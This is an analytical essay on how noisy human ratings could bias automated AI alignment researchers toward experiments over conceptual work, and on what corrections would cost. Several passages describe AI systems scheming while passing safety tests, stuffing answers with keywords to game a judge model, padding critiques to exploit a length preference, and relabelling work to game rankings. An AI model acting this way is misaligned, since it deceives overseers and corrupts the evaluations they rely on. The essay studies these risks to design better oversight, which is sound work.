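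*What just happened?* argues that practical alignment research over the past decade helped the three leading AI companies advance capabilities, so much that the distinction between the two kinds of research lost most of its meaning. If so, favouring measurable alignment work could also speed up the development of dangerous systems. But the effect would depend on the project. A method that makes chatbots more helpful gives companies a better product, whereas a test for hidden deception may not.

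### What an experiment's score leaves out

Most of these arguments assume that people can evaluate empirical work fairly well, which Bowkis and colleagues question. They argue that capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want to improve, so they can train a model, test it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a system would do something harmful after deployment, and they cannot safely find out by deploying it and waiting. They have to study proxies, such as honesty tests, signals inside the model, or the behaviour of weaker models. Judging what the results imply for the system they care about is a fuzzy task.

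The experts who gave the benchmark study scores of 6, 7 and 7 may have agreed that it was competent, with clear questions and enough data. They may not have asked whether a chatbot's tendency to give way about simple facts is evidence of how a more capable system would behave when people try to switch it off. If they had, their scores might have been as far apart as those for the essay, or they might have agreed and been wrong.

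A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose raters score how well researchers carried out an experiment, and their errors are unrelated to its value for safety. Then

correlation of ratings with safety value = √reliability × correlation of execution with safety value

With the earlier reliability of 0.6, ratings of experiments correlate with good execution at about 0.77, the square root of 0.6. If good execution correlates with safety value at 0.5, the ratings correlate with safety value at only 0.39. Suppose that raters of essays judge safety value directly, with a reliability of 0.3. Their ratings then correlate with safety value at 0.55, so they are a better guide to it despite being noisier. Ratings of experiments are the better guide only if execution and safety value correlate at more than about 0.71.

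Nobody seems to have measured that correlation for alignment research. The assumption about essays is also generous, because raters may score the quality of an argument rather than its importance, as the LMCA raters did. But the model shows why a developer should not treat agreement about how well researchers ran an experiment as a measure of how reliably raters judge the work's merit.

Bowkis and colleagues also consider how people combine many results into one assessment of whether a system is safe. They imagine ten papers that all suggest a new AI system is not scheming, meaning that it is not strategically pursuing a hidden goal. If all ten rely on the same assumption, they provide much less evidence than they seem to.

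Suppose we start with even odds that a system is scheming. A safe system always passes each of ten tests, and a scheming one passes each test half the time. If the tests fail independently, a system that passes all ten has only about a 0.1% chance of scheming. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests share a flaw that lets every scheming system pass them all. The chance of scheming is then about 9%. An eleventh test with the same possible flaw would reduce this by only about 0.04 percentage points. Finding out whether the flaw exists would help far more, since the chance of scheming would fall to about 0.1% if there were no flaw and rise to 50% if there were one.

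Raters who look at one paper at a time would probably miss this difference. The eleventh test might be as well designed as the first and deserve the same score for execution, although it adds almost nothing. An essay that questions the shared assumption, or an experiment that tests it, could be worth much more.

Choosing between research directions is therefore also a fuzzy task. Bowkis and colleagues say people have to judge whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. Ratings of individual papers would not show a gap in the research, just as they might not show that scientists who use AI are studying a narrower range of topics.

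Leike is less worried about these judgements. He accepts that errors shared by many AI researchers are a concern, but expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time and to adjust their instructions when they notice such errors. He also thinks most small judgement calls within a project don't matter much.

Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned about errors that people do not notice. Training on human approval removes the errors reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model under study that it is being tested.

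None of this makes essays easier to judge, since the same raters would evaluate them with the same blind spots and fewer outside checks. The proxy argument makes raters' confidence a weaker reason to reward experiments, but it is not a reason to favor essays.

### Whether the second step would arrive in time

Carlsmith's sequence could justify favouring empirical work at first, but only if all three steps are finished before someone builds a system whose safety depends on the conceptual research.

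Suppose this will happen in 36 months. Automating empirical research takes 12 months, improving the evaluation of conceptual work takes another 12, and automating and carrying out the conceptual research takes 9, so the sequence finishes with three months to spare. Suppose also that the second step would take only three months if the automated researchers worked on nothing else, and takes 12 because they spend a quarter of their effort on it. If a bias in their training reduces that share to a tenth, the second step takes 30 months and the whole sequence takes 51. Even if they worked twice as fast during this step, the sequence would finish just as time ran out.

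Such a bias is plausible because experiments on oversight are easiest to score when someone already knows the right answers. Raters can tell whether an oversight method helps people find errors in computer code or mathematics. Carlsmith acknowledges that these experiments are harder to run in philosophy or in forecasting the distant future, where the right answers are harder to establish and experts agree less about what counts as good work. Yet these subjects are the closest to conceptual alignment research. AI researchers trained on ratings might therefore produce a lot of oversight research, mostly on work that people could already evaluate. This could delay the third step even if everyone agreed that empirical research should come first.

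The second step also depends on whether results from checkable tasks apply to uncheckable ones. A system might learn to produce research that looks good to people instead of research that is good. On easy problems, research that looks good would usually be good, so the system would pass every test, and the difference would appear only on problems that people could not check. Bowkis and colleagues similarly note that nobody can directly measure generalisation to a task without being able to evaluate performance on it.

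Carlsmith hopes that several methods together, including studying models' internal workings, can partly make up for this. He also suggests that the third step might be easier than it looks, because he finds current AI systems better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates and because conceptual research does not have to wait for slow experiments.

If the early systems are scheming, people would want to use them only for research that they could check closely. Carlsmith thinks this is more feasible for experiments than for arguments, which strengthens the case for starting with empirical work. But scheming systems could also behave well on purpose during studies of generalisation, which weakens the case because the second step relies on those studies. Carlsmith thinks the first systems able to do expert-level alignment research may well not be scheming, especially if developers build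 them soon and with methods like today's.

Hubinger supports the plan to automate alignment research but gives several reasons for people to keep working on the hard problems themselves. Developers may have to solve some of these problems before they can trust an automated researcher, and a race between companies may leave too little time at the end. He also argues that people who have not done this research will not know what they are automating and cannot give the system useful feedback.

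The point about feedback applies to ratings too. If both people and AI systems move to work that is easy to score, fewer experts will have recent experience of conceptual research. Their ratings of it may then become noisier, and a training process that penalises noise would push automated researchers further towards experiments. By the time a developer reached the third step, it might have more trouble finding people who could judge an automated researcher's conceptual work.

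## Possible corrections and their costs

A developer who wants a particular mix of experiments and essays can try to keep raters' doubt from changing that mix. Some corrections make the ratings more reliable. Others change how ratings become rewards, or stop the system from choosing which research to do.

### More raters and clearer instructions

Averaging more ratings makes noisy scores more reliable, which weakens the premise that empirical work gets more reliable ratings. The earlier formula for the reliability of an average, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910, also shows how many raters a developer needs. If one rating has reliability r and the target is R, then

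number of raters = R × (1 − r) ÷ (r × (1 − R))

Suppose the target reliability is 0.8. With the reliabilities assumed earlier, the formula gives 2.7 raters for an experiment (r = 0.6) and 9.3 for an essay (r = 0.3), which round up to 3 and 10. For 100 works of each kind, the developer therefore needs 300 ratings of experiments and 1,000 of essays.

The gap can be wider if raters only choose between two works. In the earlier pairwise example, a majority of three raters was right about experiments 90% of the time, and matching that on essays would take a panel of roughly 40.

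Single ratings of grant proposals are similarly unreliable. Hesselberg and colleagues cite reliabilities between 0.17 and 0.37, so a reliability of 0.75 would take 6 to 15 reviewers. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a simulation by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in which the ideal number was four, which even the NIH would find hard to arrange for every proposal. Four raters would raise the reliability of an essay's score from 0.3 to 0.63, about the same as a single rater's score for an experiment.

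Finding the raters who often disagree with the others and correcting their scores would be cheaper, but it would probably help little. In the Norwegian data, only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement came from stable tendencies of individual reviewers.

Averaging also does not remove errors that all raters share, and it can hide them. In the earlier example of shared errors, essay raters agree as much as they would if their reliability were 0.6. A developer who relied on that agreement would hire three raters and believe that their average had a reliability of 0.82, when it was actually 0.41. Ten raters would raise it only to 0.47.

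Clearer instructions might improve each rating, so that fewer are needed. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, tested a short training video on 75 professors of public health. Those who watched it agreed with one another more, scored more accurately and spent longer reading the criteria than those who did not, even if they were experienced reviewers. However, their task was to match summary descriptions to points on the NIH's scale, which has right answers. The study shows that training helps people use a scale, but not that it settles disputes about a proposal's merit.

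LMCA's raters also scored arguments in context instead of conclusions, and they agreed with each other fairly well. This took a lot of expert time. Short items took 5 to 15 minutes each to rate. At that rate, the 2,140 ratings in the 2026 version would take about 180 to 535 hours, and longer texts take longer. At least four people spent seven or eight hours discussing 52 critiques, which is more than half an hour of expert time per critique.

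A developer could save time by having raters discuss only the works on which their scores differ widely. Cooper and colleagues found that some large gaps in the correctness scores arose because raters had misjudged by eye how much of a critique was true, and that these gaps were easy to resolve. But raters would never discuss an error they all made, because their scores would not differ widely. Discussion may also achieve less than it seems to, since Pina and colleagues cite studies in which panel meetings reduced disagreement between reviewers without making the final score more reliable.

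Bowkis and colleagues list other ways to improve human judgement. Developers could select and train raters carefully, require AI agents to point out the important decisions in their work, or use the Delphi method, in which experts revise anonymous judgements over several rounds. The researchers expect these measures to fall short on the hardest tasks because human judgement itself is limited.

Even with accurate ratings of arguments, a developer would not know which research agenda is best. Suppose an agenda for building AI systems that accept correction depends on ten claims, and the argument for each has a 90% chance of being sound. If these chances are independent, there is only about a 35% chance that all ten arguments are sound, although a rater who saw them one by one would rate each highly. The agenda's value also depends on what else researchers could do with the time. And because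 LMCA rates critiques, a system trained on its ratings might get better at objecting to other people's agendas without getting better at devising its own.

### Scoring each kind of work against its own kind

A developer can instead accept that the ratings are noisy and change how it converts them into rewards. This addresses the premise that noise lowers the reward for essays or weakens learning from them. One method subtracts the average rating for that kind of work from each rating, then divides by that kind's standard deviation. The raw ratings in the earlier model have standard deviations of 1.29 for experiments and 1.83 for essays, so a rating 3 points above its kind's average becomes 2.32 for an experiment and 1.64 for an essay. The rewards for both kinds then have the same average and spread, and neither kind earns more overall. As with the equal quotas described earlier, the loss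 of quality can be small.

The NIH has used a similar correction since 1988. It converts scores into percentiles within each review panel, because panels competing for a common budget had an incentive to inflate their scores. Adda and Ottaviani argue in *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation* that such rules can favour fields with noisier evaluation.

In one model of research funding, each field receives money in proportion to its applications, so applicants in every field have the same average chance of success. If reviewers in a field judge accurately, its weaker researchers know they will lose and don't apply, so the field's budget shrinks. Noisy reviews give weaker researchers a chance, so more of them apply and the budget grows. If evaluation were perfect, researchers who wouldn't win funding would drop out and the budget would fall. The next-weakest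 would then drop out, and this would continue until nobody applied.

Adda and Ottaviani tested this using a change at the European Research Council, which had applied the rule separately within three broad groups of subjects and from 2015 applied it across all of them. Funding for the social sciences and humanities then rose by 60%, while funding for the life sciences fell by 20%. Across panels, an increase of one standard deviation in evaluation noise raised applications and budget share by 0.4 standard deviations each.

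An AI system doesn't pay to apply for a grant, but it could respond to a similar incentive. Suppose a developer rewards works that score above the level reached by the top tenth of their kind:

| True quality of the work | Chance of reward as an experiment | Chance of reward as an essay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 2% | 6% |
| 1 | 21% | 19% |
| 2 | 66% | 41% |

Giving essays and experiments equal rewards overall doesn't remove a system's reason to prefer one of them. A system that does average work would triple its chance of a reward by writing essays, while an excellent one would still do better with experiments.

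Scoring each kind of work separately also discards real differences in merit between kinds. If all the essays in a batch were poor, the best of them would still get as high a reward as the best experiment.

Ranking each work only against others of its kind would give a system a reason to game the labels. An experiment that ranks in the middle of its own kind might rank near the top of a weak set of conceptual essays, so the system could add pages of discussion until someone classified the work as conceptual. Many works really are mixed, and Carlsmith notes that the boundary between the kinds moves as more ideas become testable. The developer would have to decide where each mixed work belongs, which is another fuzzy judgement.

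### Judges trained on expert ratings

Having ten experts rate each essay would be far too slow for reinforcement learning. A good enough judge model could score any number of essays consistently, which would weaken the premise about reliability. The judge trained on LMCA produces its rating in one step, without random sampling, so it always gives the same score to the same text. In the follow-up experiment in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, longer training on only 262 rated critiques cut the judge's ranking error from 0.111 to 0.053.

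Further training may not always be necessary. Cooper and colleagues report that a model can rate a new argument fairly accurately if it is first given the scoring guide and three rated arguments against the same position. This would let a developer reuse a few expert ratings, at least for positions on which experts have already rated arguments.

A judge that always gives the same answer the same score has no random noise, so all its errors are systematic. A system trained on its scores can learn to exploit those errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic process that rewrote an AI agent's instructions to raise a judge's scores. The judge favoured certain keywords, and the rewritten instructions made the agent begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the passage added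 nothing of substance. Testing on a small sample can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. One judge agreed exactly with human labels 80% of the time on the cases used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set.

Some evidence of gaming comes from unrealistic tests. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* re-examines a study that concluded that training on feedback teaches models to mislead people. In one of the study's tasks, the judge used in training saw questions about a story, the answers and the arguments for them, but not the story. It could therefore reward plausible arguments but could not meaningfully reward correct answers. This weakens the study's conclusion, but it also suggests that judges of research should see the material the research is based on. A judge that reads an AI system's report without the data, or an essay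 without the literature it discusses, would have the same handicap.

A judge that gives accurate probabilities for its verdicts might be harder to exploit. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that such a judge's probabilities stayed accurate while the model it was training changed. On 1,758 problems that the model mostly got wrong at first, training with the judge still helped, but less than training on the correct answers. These problems all had answer keys, so the researchers could check the judge's probabilities. For conceptual essays, a developer would need new expert ratings to check them.

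A judge that reports its uncertainty accurately could also bring back the bias it was meant to remove. If it is right about experiments 80% of the time and about essays 60% of the time, its probabilities will be 0.8 or 0.2 for experiments and 0.6 or 0.4 for essays, so improving an essay earns a smaller reward. Giving essays more extreme probabilities would increase that reward, but it would also give the system more errors to exploit.

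Nobody appears to have used the LMCA judge as a reward yet, so we don't know how quickly a system would learn to exploit it or whether its essays would improve first.

### Debate and decomposition

Another way to help a judge is to have an AI system argue against the work. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. One model learned both to write solutions and to criticise them. A weaker model judged eight times whether each solution's answer was correct. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solution, the writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

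Without a critic, the writer soon learned to persuade the judge of wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. The writer's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider this small gain less important than accuracy staying high afterwards. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

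The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long texts. In early trials its criticisms kept getting longer, and it won almost every debate. Limiting criticisms to 150 words solved this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit stops the critic from making detailed or subtle points. That could be a serious drawback for essays, since a strict limit might produce more of the unclear critiques that divided LMCA's raters.

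The experiment also used problems with definite answers, and it is unclear how well debate would work where experts disagree about which side won. Decomposition is meant to reduce this difficulty by splitting a question into parts that people can judge more easily. In a debate, for example, the two sides might narrow their disagreement to a single step, and the judge would rule only on that step.

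Bowkis and colleagues object that some parts of a decomposed problem will still need judgement. For example, to assess whether a new system is scheming, someone has to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is. Existing methods assume that one person can answer each such question clearly and correctly, but experts may disagree about a part as much as about the whole. Decomposition would still help if the parts were easier to judge, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often they are in alignment research.

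They also object that the answers may be hard to combine. If a conclusion follows logically from its parts, someone who has checked every part can accept the conclusion. A safety assessment instead combines many uncertain results, which may be wrong for related reasons.

These relations can be hard to see. Suppose an assessment relies on three papers, each with a 50% chance of being wrong. If they are independent, all three are wrong one time in eight. Now suppose the third paper is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. All three are then wrong one time in four, but a reviewer who checked every pair would miss this, because learning that one paper is wrong still doesn't change the odds that another is.

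Bowkis and colleagues suggest a partial remedy in which an AI agent condenses a large body of research into a few new results. Developers would score these results by how well another agent could use them to predict the conclusions of the original research. People would then have fewer pieces of evidence to combine, but the condensed results could preserve any error that the original conclusions shared.

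Debate and decomposition both work best on arguments that break into separate steps. A system trained with them might write more essays but avoid those that require weighing many considerations at once. The bias towards easily scored work would then affect which essays the system writes, instead of whether it writes essays or runs experiments.

### Formal proof

For the mathematical part of agent foundations, developers can almost eliminate noise in judgments of correctness by using Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. AI systems can now produce Lean proofs in bulk. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. Human referees could not have checked that many papers quickly.

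Proof-checking would also let raters spend all their time on what the theorems mean. They would still have to decide whether a definition captures the intended idea.

For example, suppose a system defines an agent as accepting correction if it expects to do equally well whether or not people press its off switch. The system then proves that such an agent has no incentive to stop them. Lean can confirm the proof, but it can't check whether the definition is good. Many people would say that accepting correction includes keeping the switch working, and this agent would have no incentive to do that either.

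If developers rewarded verified proofs, a system would have reason to choose definitions that make theorems easy to prove. It could produce many correct results about a notion of agency that applies to no real machine. The bias would then favour theory that researchers can formalise, and agent foundations might appear to thrive while its hardest questions received less attention.

A developer could require good ratings for the definitions as well as a valid proof. This would bring the noise back, but only for the part of the work that needs human judgement.

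### Scoring against later results

All these methods judge work by how good it looks now. A developer could instead score an AI system on research problems that people have already solved, as long as the solutions appeared after the system's training data ended. Bowkis and colleagues propose this mainly as a way to measure AI agents and test training methods. For example, researchers could give an agent the notes, code and meeting records from the first half of a project, then compare its work on the second half with what the human team did.

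Such scores would depend less on raters' tastes and could reveal errors that all raters share. They also bear on the premise about merit, because they could show whether a line of research produced useful results. However, an agent that chose a different approach from the human team might get less credit than it deserved, because nobody would know what its approach would have produced.

The bigger problem is that later results rarely settle conceptual questions. Suppose they settle the questions in 80% of experiments but only 10% of essays, and a developer gives no reward for unsettled work. An essay would then receive, on average, an eighth of the reward of an equally good experiment. A correction meant to help essays would create a bias against them much larger than the original one.

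Unseen research is also scarce. If a model's training data ended in January 2026, a developer testing it in October would have only nine months of new work to use. Bowkis and colleagues suggest running some experiments on weaker models with earlier cutoffs, for which more completed research is available. But this means assuming that what works for weaker models also works for stronger ones.

Delayed scores may be more useful for checking raters than for training a system. A developer could give raters the original essays on ideas about deceptive AI that have since become testable, withhold the later results, and see whether high ratings predicted which ideas held up. The developer would have to exclude raters who already knew the results. The sample would contain only ideas that became testable, but it would still provide some evidence about errors that raters share.

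### Leaving the choice of agenda to people

The remaining correction keeps the ratings as they are but stops the system from choosing which agendas to work on. People would decide how much work it does on each one, and the developer would compare each output only with others on the same assignment. If the developer asked for 70 experiments and 30 essays, noisy ratings could not change those numbers.

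The system could still drift within an assignment, and Anthropic's two studies had different results on how long assigned directions keep agents working on different things. Because essay ratings are noisy, the system would still learn less about writing good essays than about doing good experiments. After a few rounds, the people in charge might reasonably conclude that the system was bad at essays and assign fewer of them, which would bring back the bias.

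These people also have biases. Adda and Ottaviani note that expert reviewers tend to argue for more funding for their own field at the expense of others. If most of the people who set an AI researcher's agenda were experimentalists, they might choose experiments even if noisy ratings had no influence on them. They might also prefer projects with clear measures of success because such projects are easier to defend to their managers.

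People would at least make these choices openly. Others could see that a developer had assigned 30% of the work to essays and argue for a different figure, whereas a shift caused by a training penalty might go unnoticed. This advantage may not last into the later stage of automation that Bowkis and colleagues describe, when people would choose from a list of research directions written by the agents. If training had taught the agents to prefer easily rated work, they might leave essays off the list.

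| Correction | Premise it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More raters for noisier work | Empirical work gets more reliable ratings | Leaves errors that all raters share |
| Rating arguments in context | Empirical work gets more reliable ratings | Takes hours of expert time and doesn't rate whole agendas |
| Scoring each kind against its own | Noise lowers rewards or weakens learning | Discards real differences in merit and invites relabelling |
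| Judges trained on expert ratings | Empirical work gets more reliable ratings | The system can learn to exploit the judge |
| Debate and decomposition | Empirical work gets more reliable ratings | Parts still need judgement, and related evidence is hard to combine |
| Formal proof | Empirical work gets more reliable ratings | Can't check definitions, so favours theory that is easy to formalise |
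| Scoring against later results | Empirical work gets more reliable ratings, and partly the premise about merit | Later results settle few conceptual questions |
| People choose the agenda | The system can choose its work | Moves the bias to those people |
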